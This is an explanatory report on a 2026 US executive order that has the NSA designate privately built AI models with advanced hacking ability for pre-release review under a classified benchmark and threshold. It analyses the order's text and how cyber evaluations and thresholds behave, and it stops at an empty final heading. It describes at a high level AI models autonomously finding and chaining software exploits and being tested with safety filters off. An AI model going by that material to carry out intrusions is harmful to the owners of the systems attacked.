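# Designating private AI systems for national security review using non-public criteria

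## What designation means and why the United States began reviewing AI models

Since June 2026, US security agencies have had a formal process for examining some privately built AI models before their developers release them. President Donald Trump created it through Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) ("the order"). An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies and needs no vote in Congress. This one covers models that are unusually good at breaking into computer systems or defending them. The required level of ability is secret, so a company can read the order and still not know whether its own model counts.

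Officially, developers take part voluntarily. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, the Axios journalist VandeHei (2026) reported on 6 December that the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles code-breaking and electronic intelligence, examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew and occasionally slows them down. He wrote that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and that the arrangement is somewhat "like a secret regulatory regime". He identified neither the models nor his sources. If he is right, how the government chooses which models to examine matters a great deal.

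### From benchmark to designation

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model about as capable as the most advanced ones at the time, so models stop qualifying as better ones arrive. Because it is general-purpose, the same model drafts letters, writes software and answers medical questions, and its skill at finding security flaws comes with those abilities. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement that set off the events described below, Anthropic attributed its new model's hacking ability to its strength in coding and reasoning. Officials who worry about one skill therefore end up reviewing a whole commercial product.

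Designation is the official decision that a model belongs to the reviewed category, which the order calls "covered frontier model". It does not change the model, but it leads to certain dealings between the developer and officials. Under the order, the developer can give the government up to 30 days of access before passing the model to "trusted partners", organisations that may use it before its general release. The government helps choose these partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, compares the category to the goods covered by the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of arms and of civilian technology with military uses, such as sensors and lasers. The administration also has harsher tools, and in June it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to a model.

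Suppose the NSA has a set of 200 simulated break-ins. That set is a benchmark: a fixed collection of tasks for measuring what a model can do. A model completes 130 of them. Whether 130 is enough to matter depends on the threshold, a cut-off that somebody has to choose, say 120. The designation comes last, when the official with the authority to do so declares the model covered. (These figures are invented; the real ones are classified.)

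The government could publish any one of these and keep the others secret, and what developers learned would depend on which one it published. A developer who knew that the cut-off was 120 out of 200 but had never seen the tasks would learn almost nothing. A developer with the tasks but not the cut-off could at least test its model and track the score as it rose from one version to the next. Even a developer with both would have some doubt about whether its model would be designated if the official were free to designate a model below the cut-off or exempt one above it.

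### Classified, withheld or never defined

People who call the process secret can mean that its criteria are classified, withheld, or undefined. Criteria are classified when an official has formally decided to keep them secret, and anyone who discloses them without authority can face punishment. Criteria are withheld when the government has them in writing but has chosen not to publish them, whether or not they are classified. If nobody has defined the criteria, there is nothing in writing to publish or leak.

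The American process has examples of each. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported on 3 August that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified. The framework, which sets out how developers take part, was not classified, but the White House would not disclose its contents or say who had seen it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, so the government was mainly withholding the document from the public and smaller rivals. The White House had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The law firm Fenwick, in *What the new AI executive order means for businesses that use AI*, described the test for becoming a trusted partner as "still-undefined" and warned its clients that early access to a model could be a real competitive advantage.

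A criterion can go from undefined to classified without the public ever seeing it. When the Congressional Research Service published its briefing on 9 July, "covered frontier model" had no definition, and the order had given the agencies until 1 August to write one. By 3 August there was a classified threshold. Outsiders cannot tell whether a test for choosing trusted partners exists today, because the framework that may contain it is unpublished.

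These differences matter in practice. The government would have to declassify a classified threshold before publishing it, and officials can argue that publication would help an adversary or let a developer train its model to score just below the threshold. Those arguments are much weaker for an unclassified document about procedure, which the White House could post online at any time. An undefined criterion is harder to judge. It may only mean that the work is unfinished, but until the criterion is defined, a developer is in one respect worse off than under a classified one, because even an official with every clearance could not look it up.

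### How the order came about

The US government had used a published criterion before. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which required companies to report to the government on "dual-use foundation models". They had to disclose their training plans, how they protected the finished parameters, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to draw out dangerous behaviour. The definition covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could, for instance, help a non-expert make a biological weapon, or automate the discovery and exploitation of software flaws. Judging whether a model meets that definition takes testing and some argument, but the order also included a numerical threshold. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions,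 companies had to report any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. A developer could check this from its own computing records before testing the model, although the amount of arithmetic is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The process that eventually followed is voluntary, and its criterion is secret.

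For more than a year, the new administration showed little interest in filling the gap. At a Paris summit, Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and argued that the countries that built AI would come out ahead. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* quoted the line when the policy changed.

US policy changed because of a product announcement. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It had found nearly all of them without human steering. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for being hard to attack, that let anyone crash a machine running it by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and in a line of code that automated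 tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. In the Linux kernel, the core software of most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. Maintainers had fixed all of these by the time of the announcement. Anthropic withheld the details of many of the others until they were fixed.

The company did not offer Mythos Preview to the public. It gave the model to Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and others, including more than 40 additional organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a comparable model. A private firm was therefore running an early-access scheme, with trusted partners it chose itself, two months before the government had one. OpenAI soon did much the same with GPT-5.5 Cyber. *New Light-Touch Trump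 AI Cyber Executive Order*, a paper by two analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, treats the two schemes as proof that developers, not the federal government, were setting the pace. It also reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of leading financial firms to an urgent meeting about Mythos.

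By early May the White House was discussing much more than the order eventually contained. Bloomberg Government's *White House Weighs AI Working Group, Model Testing, NYT Reports* (2026) relayed a New York Times report of a proposed government review process for new models. Two days later Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said that future models should reach the public only after "they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The Food and Drug Administration can keep a medicine off the market, so Hassett was in effect describing a licence. Axios reported that other officials wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block them, which is much closer to what Trump signed.

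The first descriptions of the draft made it sound stricter than it was. Axios' *Scoop* said companies would share their models at least 90 days before public release. The leaked text, which Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed in full, gave the government up to 90 days before release to trusted partners. The difference matters to a company in a hurry, and some of the alarm that followed may have been about a 90-day minimum that the leaked text did not contain.

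Trump was due to sign the executive order on 21 May, with technology executives around him. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some guests were already flying in. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. David Sacks, his former AI czar and still an adviser, had called him that morning. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI had also spoken with him since the previous evening, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Sacks reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating, that a voluntary review would eventually become compulsory, and that any review would slow American firms and help Chinese ones. Gizmodo also relayed the explanation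 that too few chief executives could make it to the photo opportunity.

Some objections were narrower. An industry source who spoke to Axios wondered whether a model's 90 days with the US government would prevent the company from sharing it with allied countries that wanted to run their own safety tests. Frazier and Rozenshtein, two law professors who wanted the order signed, conceded that a company taking part would release its models later than one that stayed out. They also warned that a classified benchmark, together with a say over who becomes a trusted partner, gives officials a way to favor particular companies. They thought these drawbacks were acceptable because, without an order, the government would keep getting access through back channels, on terms set case by case. That is a fair argument against cancelling the order, but it is less convincing as a promise of what the order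 would achieve if VandeHei is right that much of the NSA's review still happens out of public view.

Trump also faced pressure from the other side. Days before the planned ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other populist-right figures had urged him to make testing mandatory, and Bessent was reportedly among the officials who wanted the order signed.

Trump signed the order in private on 2 June. The government's window had shrunk from 90 days to 30, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* credited Sacks with the shorter window and the voluntary design, and said that he and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, had pushed for the clause ruling out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The shorter window is new, but the draft that Gizmodo printed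 already had the voluntary design and the clause, the latter word for word. Either Sacks had won them in an earlier round or the source gave him too much credit. The only other notable change BGR found was the addition of the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the agencies must consult. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and formerly Vance's counsel, thought that Sacks had won the battle over delay and "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway".

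The two texts describe the classified benchmarking process in identical words, and both leave the determination to the director of the NSA. The reported quarrel in May was over the number of days and how voluntary the scheme would be, and does not seem to have involved the secrecy of the test.

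## How the order and the framework select a model

Section 3 of the order, which is under 400 words long, is the only official text the public can read on how the government selects a model. The working procedure is in the framework. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), which summarises the government's filing in a lawsuit over the documents, describes the framework as a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The public knows its contents only through unnamed people who spoke to reporters after the White House briefed companies on 4 August. The wording of section 3 is therefore much firmer evidence than anything reported about the framework.

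### Who builds the test and who decides

The Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and the Department of Homeland Security must build the test. The Department of War acts through the director of the NSA, and Homeland Security acts through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). All three departments must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, and the Commerce Department through its standards institute, NIST.

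Paragraph (a) requires a "classified benchmarking process" to assess the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. It also requires a threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) pointed out that the order does not define "advanced cyber capabilities", and expected the definition to emerge from the classified process. A developer cannot tell from the text whether the phrase means finding flaws in software, writing code that exploits them, carrying out a whole break-in unaided, or defending a network.

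The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and, "as appropriate", others from the Department of War. The Treasury helps build the test and NIST advises on it, but neither is listed among those the director consults.

The words "such a determination" are ambiguous. The previous sentence mentions determining only the threshold, so a strict reader could conclude that the director sets the threshold and that the order names nobody to apply it to particular models. Most readers think the director does both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads the order this way, and objects that a single official then writes the standard and decides who meets it, with no outside expert able to catch a mistake. The duty to consult partly answers this objection,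 since CISA has its own technical staff, but the people consulted have no vote and all work for the government.

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) and other reports say the threshold is classified, but the order uses "classified" to describe the benchmarking process. If setting the threshold is part of that process, the threshold is classified too. If it is a separate task for the three departments, someone would have to decide separately to classify the number. Officials have very probably treated it as secret either way, but the order did not clearly require them to.

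The agencies are to share "such assessments with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". "Such assessments" more naturally means the results of testing models, though Axios took it to cover the threshold. An official could comply by sending a developer a full breakdown of its model's scores, a one-word answer, or nothing, if he judged that appropriate. The order does not settle who makes that judgement, or whether a developer's staff would need security clearances to read about their own model.

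### How a developer asks

Paragraph (b) tells the agencies to design a voluntary framework "with AI developers". Among other things, developers "would be able to" ask the government whether a model "under development" is covered. A developer could therefore ask before training is finished, which is useful to a company deciding when to launch. The order does not set a deadline for the answer or list what the developer must submit.

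The order also doesn't make designation conditional on a request from the developer. Under paragraph (a) alone, the NSA could test a model that is already on sale and declare it covered without the company's involvement. It is unclear what would happen next, because every later step in the order depends on the developer's cooperation.

### The 30 days

The 30 days of government access are counted back from the planned release "to other trusted partners", not from the public launch. News reports often get this wrong. In the Fortune story *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) wrote that laboratories have up to 30 days to submit their models before public release. This changes the end point and turns a period of access into a deadline. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026)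 describes the period correctly.

The White House may have caused some of the confusion. Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, cites an official fact sheet on the order. According to Gao, the fact sheet gives the government and the trusted partners a shared period of up to 30 days' early access before the public release. The process in the order Trump signed is longer, because the partners get access after the government does, for a period with no maximum length. A developer that allows 30 days between handing over a model and selling it could underestimate the wait by weeks. The order also gives no date to count back from if a developer has no trusted partners and wants to release directly to the public.

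The start of the period is just as uncertain. The 30 days apply to covered models, so the designation ought to come first. But the NSA can hardly score a model without testing it, and the order doesn't limit how long this testing may take. Agencies could count the testing towards the 30 days or start counting afterwards. The order also ties the period to the developer's planned release date, which can change. It doesn't specify whether the government gets more time if the launch slips by two weeks or the company retrains the model halfway through the period.

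The order sets out no next step for when the period ends. Officials do not have to approve the model, report on it or give it back, and section 3 gives them no power to refuse it or extend the period. The order also does not state what officials should do with their access. It requires only protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, along with rules on insider risk, use and nondisclosure. A developer still waiting on day 31 could not use the order to enforce the limit, because section 5(c) states that the order creates no enforceable right. The law firm Skadden suggested in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) that developers consider whether to build the period into their release timetables.

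### Trusted partners

The order gives only two aims to guide the joint choice of trusted partners: secure innovation and better cybersecurity for critical infrastructure. It does not specify whose decision prevails if the developer wants a partner and the government objects.

According to Bot Mutiny, the government listed 28 records in the lawsuit, nearly all of them emails telling AI laboratories which partners were cleared to use a covered model before release. Officials had drawn the names from confidential customer lists submitted to the White House Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD). Developers therefore seem to propose their own customers and officials seem to decide which of them may go ahead, which would give officials something close to a veto. The earliest record dates from 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework. Either officials were already treating some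 model as covered before the written procedure existed, or the government applied the label later, when it described the emails.

Elsewhere, the order promotes wider access to covered models. Section 2 directs CISA to help agencies, local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The order does not make clear whether a rural hospital that gets a model this way counts as a trusted partner.

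### The disclaimer of licensing

Paragraph (c) rules out mandatory licensing. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argued that the administration conceded very little by including it, because it could not lawfully have created a mandatory scheme without relying on an existing statute, which the order does not do, or getting a new one from Congress.

That seems right about section 3, but the disclaimer applies only to that section. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including the export controls that the administration used against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order. A developer that declines review breaks no rule in the order but remains exposed to those powers. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, went further, telling Gao that once the White House decides a model is a national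 security risk, its developer has no room to refuse. *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, is more measured. It describes the order as "voluntary in form" but notes how much permanent machinery it builds.

### What companies heard on 4 August

The day after the White House announced that the framework was complete, its staff privately briefed invited companies on it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia attended. Accounts differ on how many companies were there. Gao reported more than ten, and Forlini mentioned several smaller ones. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said only a handful were present when officials discussed the framework. There may have been several sessions, since Axios wrote of "meetings".

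Forlini called the document a draft and could not establish whether it was final. The date of 31 July and the White House's statement both suggest that the text is finished, though it may still change. Two people familiar with the meeting told the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that some in the industry felt they had received little guidance. Others attributed this to a framework that will change with the technology. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that officials told the companies the public would not see the framework, but also promised them a public event later in August to promote it.

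Axios published the fullest account of the contents, citing several people briefed on the meetings. According to Axios, a covered frontier model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk, which Nolan's source confirmed. Companies with less advanced systems expect to fall outside the framework, but without a definition they cannot tell how far behind the leaders a model must be to be excluded.

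The framework excludes open-weight models, while section 3 of the order refers only to "AI models". According to Axios, an express clause provides that nothing in the framework restricts open models after their release. This makes some sense, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Before release, however, an open-weight model is on its developer's servers just as a closed one is, and the government could examine it there. The two differ at that stage only in what the company intends to do next. A company that has not decided whether to publish the parameters cannot be sure whether the exclusion applies to its model, and Nolan found that firms working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model even if they wanted to. Officials have said that they may include open models later, according to the Daily Signal.

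The exclusion also leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that worry US officials, although formally including them would achieve little. A source told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework depends on companies that want to be in the American government's "good graces", and "China doesn't care about that."

### Conditions during the review

Axios reported that during the 30 days "employees would be limited from accessing models". The models would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them. Nolan took the employees to be the developer's own. That would be a heavy burden, because AI companies use unreleased models for their own work and would have to stop using their best one for up to a month. The sentence could equally refer to government employees. The order makes protection against insider risk a condition of the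 government's access, and a developer handing over its most valuable product would want few officials to have access to it. Without the text, it is impossible to tell which reading is correct. The reports also leave out where the secure environment is, and whether officials receive a copy of the model or only a connection to it.

Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release. This makes for a better test, since an early version may behave quite differently from the released product. But it is awkward for developers, because by then customers are waiting and a marketing date is set, so each day of review does more harm. Axios noted that companies wanted clarity while their models were still in development, which the order offers.

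Officials from several offices will carry out the review, with no single agency in charge. According to Gao, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick jointly lead the work. None of them runs the NSA, whose director decides whether a model is covered. A developer might therefore learn from one part of the government that its model is covered, then deal with another part about access and partners.

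### Cyber capability and national security risk

The order and the definition that Axios reported do not match. The order covers a model if its cyber capability reaches the threshold, while the reported definition is based on national security risk in general, which could include help with biological weapons or missile design.

A model that is exceptionally good at virology but mediocre at hacking would fall below any sensible cyber threshold, so the order would not cover it, yet many officials would call it a national security risk. A model can also pass the cyber threshold without being state-of-the-art. For example, one that passes this year might still be on sale two years later, able to break into the same systems as before, after better models have overtaken it.

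The simplest explanation is that the people who spoke to Axios were paraphrasing, and used "national security risk" to mean a score above the NSA's threshold. The framework might also add conditions to the order's test, so that a model above the threshold must also be closed and state-of-the-art. In either case, the framework would not cover the virology model. But if officials can select a model because of any serious risk, the framework reaches well beyond the test that Trump ordered, and developers would need to measure more than their models' hacking ability.

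### One developer, step by step

Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes judging the framework by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer some basic questions, beginning with what makes a model covered. A hypothetical developer, Larkspur, can illustrate this test. Larkspur has 150 employees and was not invited to the August briefing. Its new model, Heron, is strong at programming. Larkspur wants to give Heron to twelve banks and hospital groups on 10 February 2027 and sell it to everyone in March.

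*Is Heron the kind of model the framework covers?* Larkspur knows that Heron is closed, because it will keep the parameters private. Heron matches the best models of the previous summer but trails the newest ones, and Larkspur cannot know whether that counts as state-of-the-art.

To judge whether Heron is above the threshold, the company runs it on a public set of simulated break-ins, and Heron completes 70% of them. The company can't tell from this result how Heron would do on the NSA's tasks or what score would make it covered.

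The order lets Larkspur ask and sets no penalty for not asking, but it does not identify the office to write to. The framework presumably does, but Larkspur has never seen it, so it writes to ONCD without knowing whether that is the right office. It also cannot tell how long an answer will take or whether asking commits it to the rest of the process. People in the industry told Semafor that companies left out of the briefing may stay away for this sort of reason.

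Larkspur gives the government access to Heron for testing on 5 January and hears on 25 January that Heron is covered. Officials may share the assessment if they think it appropriate, but in this case they choose not to. Larkspur doesn't know whether Heron passed the threshold narrowly or by a wide margin, so it cannot judge whether removing some of Heron's hacking skill would bring it back below the threshold.

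When Larkspur can release Heron to its partners depends on when the 30 days began. If they began with the testing, they end on 4 February and the launch can go ahead as planned on 10 February. If they began with the designation, they end on 24 February, two weeks after the planned launch. Larkspur could point out that 30 days is a maximum and offer the government the 16 days between 25 January and 10 February. The order does not prevent this, but Larkspur has no idea how officials would react, so it decides to wait until the 24th. In the meantime, it does not know whether its own engineers, who use Heron every day, have to stop using it.

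Larkspur submits a list of twelve customers as proposed partners, and officials clear nine. Larkspur can see which three were rejected, but because it does not know the criteria, it cannot tell them what to change or predict whether a replacement would be cleared.

Larkspur receives no message on 24 February. It needs no permission under the order, so it gives Heron to the nine partners. It may also choose the date of the public launch, because section 3 does not set one. But it cannot find out whether officials are satisfied, or whether they have not finished and might use another power if Heron goes on sale in March.

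## How a secret benchmark and threshold work

Heron scored 70% on a public set of simulated break-ins, but Larkspur could not tell from that how the model would do on the NSA's test. Testers can get very different scores from the same model, depending on which tasks they set, what tools they provide, how many attempts they allow, how much computing power they use and what they count as a pass. The NSA must have made these choices for its own test, but it has not published them.

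The closest public counterpart to the NSA's test is the work of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before and after release and publishes a good deal about its methods. Outsiders do not know how closely the NSA's test resembles AISI's, but the NSA's testers face the same choices, and AISI's results give an idea of how much each choice matters.

### How testers arrive at a score

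Many cyber tests are "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the model must find a weakness in a target system and use it to retrieve hidden text, the flag. AISI sorts its challenges into four levels, from technical non-expert to expert. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert challenge before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model whose announcement led to the order, succeeded at expert challenges 73% of the time.

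A challenge like this tests only one skill, but a real attack takes dozens of steps across several machines, so AISI also builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and has a 32-step route from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it.

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act, testers connect it to a "scaffold", software that runs the commands it writes and returns the results. A better scaffold can raise the same model's score, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that the simple scaffold AISI used makes scores lower than they could be.

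Testers also decide which protections to leave on. In an exercise with seven models and 122 runs, AISI allowed access to the open internet, which a human attacker would have, and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous behaviour. Testing without filters measures what the model could do for somebody who got round them, while testing with filters measures what an ordinary customer gets. The same model could score far above a threshold with the filters off and far below it with them on, and the NSA has not disclosed which condition it uses.

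Models behave partly at random, so one run proves little. AISI gave Mythos Preview five runs at the harder challenges and ten at The Last Ones. It also capped how much the model could read and write at 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) for the easier challenges, 50 million for the harder ones and 100 million for the ranges.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as a pass. In The Last Ones, Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of its ten attempts (30%) and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps across all ten (69%). A 50% threshold would lead to opposite decisions depending on which figure was used.

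Testers who give a model several tries at each task can report either its average success rate or the share of tasks it solved at least once. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* calls the second figure Pass@k, where k is the number of tries per task, and describes pass rates as the main statistic in AISI's testing before release. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability, reports both kinds of figure. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% on one of Irregular's suites and solved 20 of 22 challenges (91%) at least once on another. The suites differ in difficulty, so the difference in scoring explains only part of that gap.

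### From a score to a yes or no

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the NSA's test has 40 tasks, that each model gets one attempt at each, and that the NSA designates any model that solves at least 24. Suppose also that a model has a true success rate of 55%, meaning that it would solve 55% of an endless series of such tasks. On average it solves 22 of the 40, which is too few for designation, but by chance it sometimes solves 24 or more.

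The chance of a lucky day comes from the binomial distribution, which also gives the chance of at least 24 heads in 40 tosses of a weighted coin. For a true success rate *p*:

P(designated) = Σ C(40, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(40 − *k*), summed from *k* = 24 to *k* = 40

Here C(40, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* tasks out of 40. With *p* = 0.55, the formula gives about 32%. A model with a true rate of 65% solves 26 tasks on average and should be above the threshold, but it goes undesignated about 20% of the time. Both results can happen without anyone making a mistake.

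The table shows how changes to the test affect the two models.

| Test | Chance of designation, true rate 55% | Chance of designation, true rate 65% |
|---|---|---|
| 40 tasks, one attempt each, 24 to pass | 32% | 80% |
| 160 tasks, one attempt each, 96 to pass | 12% | 92% |
| 40 tasks, two attempts each, one success is enough | over 99% | over 99% |
| 40 tasks, one attempt each, four times the computing budget | 80% | 99% |

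Using 160 tasks and keeping the threshold at 60% makes both kinds of error rarer. Running each of the original 40 tasks four times and averaging the results would help as much only if all the tasks were equally hard for the model. A model that always solves 22 of them and never solves the other 18 will score 22 however often the testers repeat the test. The remaining error then comes from which 40 tasks the testers happened to write. AISI has this problem with its longest tasks, because only six would take a human expert eight hours or more.

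Changing the pass rule to allow two attempts per task has a much larger effect. A model that succeeds 55% of the time will fail twice in a row about 20% of the time, so with two attempts it solves about 80% of the tasks. A model with a true success rate of 40%, which would pass the original test less than 1% of the time, would pass the new one about 75% of the time. The increase would be smaller in practice, because a model can't solve some tasks no matter how often it tries.

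The last row of the table is based on AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which found that success on its cyber tasks rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled. The paper gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, enough to cross a threshold. That is slightly more than five percentage points per doubling, and the table uses five. AISI solved about 8% of its tasks only by raising the budget from 10 million tokens to 50 million. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model succeeded on The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so Mythos Preview would have scored zero with a cap of 20 million.

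An average run at 50 million tokens cost AISI around $10, so ten attempts at each of 40 such tasks would cost about $4,000. That is a small sum for a government, so the cost of running the test would not justify keeping it small, although writing good tasks takes time and skilled people.

The NSA must also decide what to do when it is unsure whether a model meets the threshold. OpenAI's published threshold for its own models is written in words, and one way for a model to reach the "Critical" level is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. While still testing its forthcoming Astra model, OpenAI reported that it "cannot rule out" that level. In the 40-task example, if the NSA designated every model whose usual 95% margin of error reached 60%, solving 18 tasks would be enough. If it designated only models whose whole margin was above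 60%, a model would have to solve 31. A developer who found out that the threshold was 60% would still need to know which rule applied.

### How far to trust the British numbers

Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Three successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. When AISI tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview, it completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, but luck alone could explain the increase from three. The newer checkpoint also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. This is better evidence of progress because no model had completed that range before.

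Close scores on the challenges are also hard to interpret. On the hardest set, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to AISI results of 30 April relayed by Digital Today. Earlier that month, AISI had reported a score of 73% for Mythos Preview on expert tasks. The tasks or the runs may have changed between the two reports. Mythos Preview would have been above a 70% threshold in the earlier report and below it in the later one.

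These uncertainties matter little for models that score far from the threshold. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported tests on a range with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) recounts that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Any sensible pass mark would pass both Astra models and fail Sol on this test, though AISI noted that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

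AISI disclosed two limitations of the test, so readers can discount the result accordingly. A set-up error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, so they started roughly where an attacker with a foothold would, and no security team was watching the network. AISI nevertheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models can probably do more than a test on this one network could show.

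AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and models solved it the first time it was used. The order gave American agencies 60 days to set up their entire process, so the NSA probably adapted existing tests. If those tests were no harder than AISI's, every leading model may already be above any threshold based on them.

### Compute thresholds and capability thresholds

The main alternative is a compute threshold, like the 10^26 operations in Biden's order or the 10^25 in the EU's AI Act. Its great advantage is that a developer can work out before training begins whether a model will cross it, and two developers with the same figures will get the same answer. Engineers commonly estimate training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For a model with one trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that comes to 9 × 10^25,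 just below Biden's threshold. With 20 trillion tokens it is 1.2 × 10^26, and the developer would have had to report the model.

Avoiding the threshold is just as simple, because the developer in this example could stop at 16 trillion tokens. Tech Policy Press lists other weaknesses. Better algorithms get more ability out of the same amount of computing, and further training that takes little computing can change what a finished model does without taking it over the threshold. A threshold for training compute also leaves out the computing used when somebody runs the model. AISI estimated that, at the current frontier, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthens the cyber tasks that a model can reliably complete from roughly 2 hours of human work to 14.

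A capability threshold is much closer to what worries officials, because it would catch a small model that is very good at hacking and leave out a huge one that is not. But a developer cannot know whether a model will cross the threshold until it has spent the money on training and somebody has tested the result. The order lets developers ask about a model still under development, but a model that scores below the threshold in November could be above it by its launch in January, as the two versions of Mythos Preview suggest.

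A developer also can't safely infer a new model's result from its predecessor's. AISI found that newer models did worse than older ones on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite, even though the newer models scored higher overall. Difficulty ratings are an uncertain guide too. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at 14% of the challenges that Irregular rates easy and 17% of those it rates hard.

### When the threshold depends on the best model

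People briefed on the framework told Axios that it covers models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities. If that phrase is part of the test, a model's status depends partly on what other companies release.

Suppose the NSA covers any model that solves at least 90% as many tasks as the best model. In April, the best model solves 28 of 40 tasks and another solves 26, or 93% as many, so both are covered. By October, a new model solves 36. The model that solves 26 now solves only 72% as many as the best, so it is no longer covered, even though it hasn't changed. Under a fixed threshold of 24 tasks, it would have stayed covered.

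A runner-up could also immediately become state-of-the-art if the government made a company withdraw the leading model, as it did with Anthropic's in June, and compared the rest only with models still on the market.

A good reason to use a moving threshold is that delaying one model achieves little if attackers can download another that is just as capable. AISI found that leading open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A fixed threshold would also cover more and more models, until officials were reviewing every sizeable new product. But hospitals and small councils often take years to replace old software, so a moving threshold could release a model from review while many potential victims were still exposed.

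A scale can make a measure relative even when nobody describes it that way. In July the US government's testing centre charted American and Chinese models on a scale based on Elo ratings, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Chess uses Elo ratings to rank players by their results against one another. The ratings show who is ahead, but a threshold on such a scale would need a fixed reference point to mean the same thing from year to year.

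### The case for secret tests

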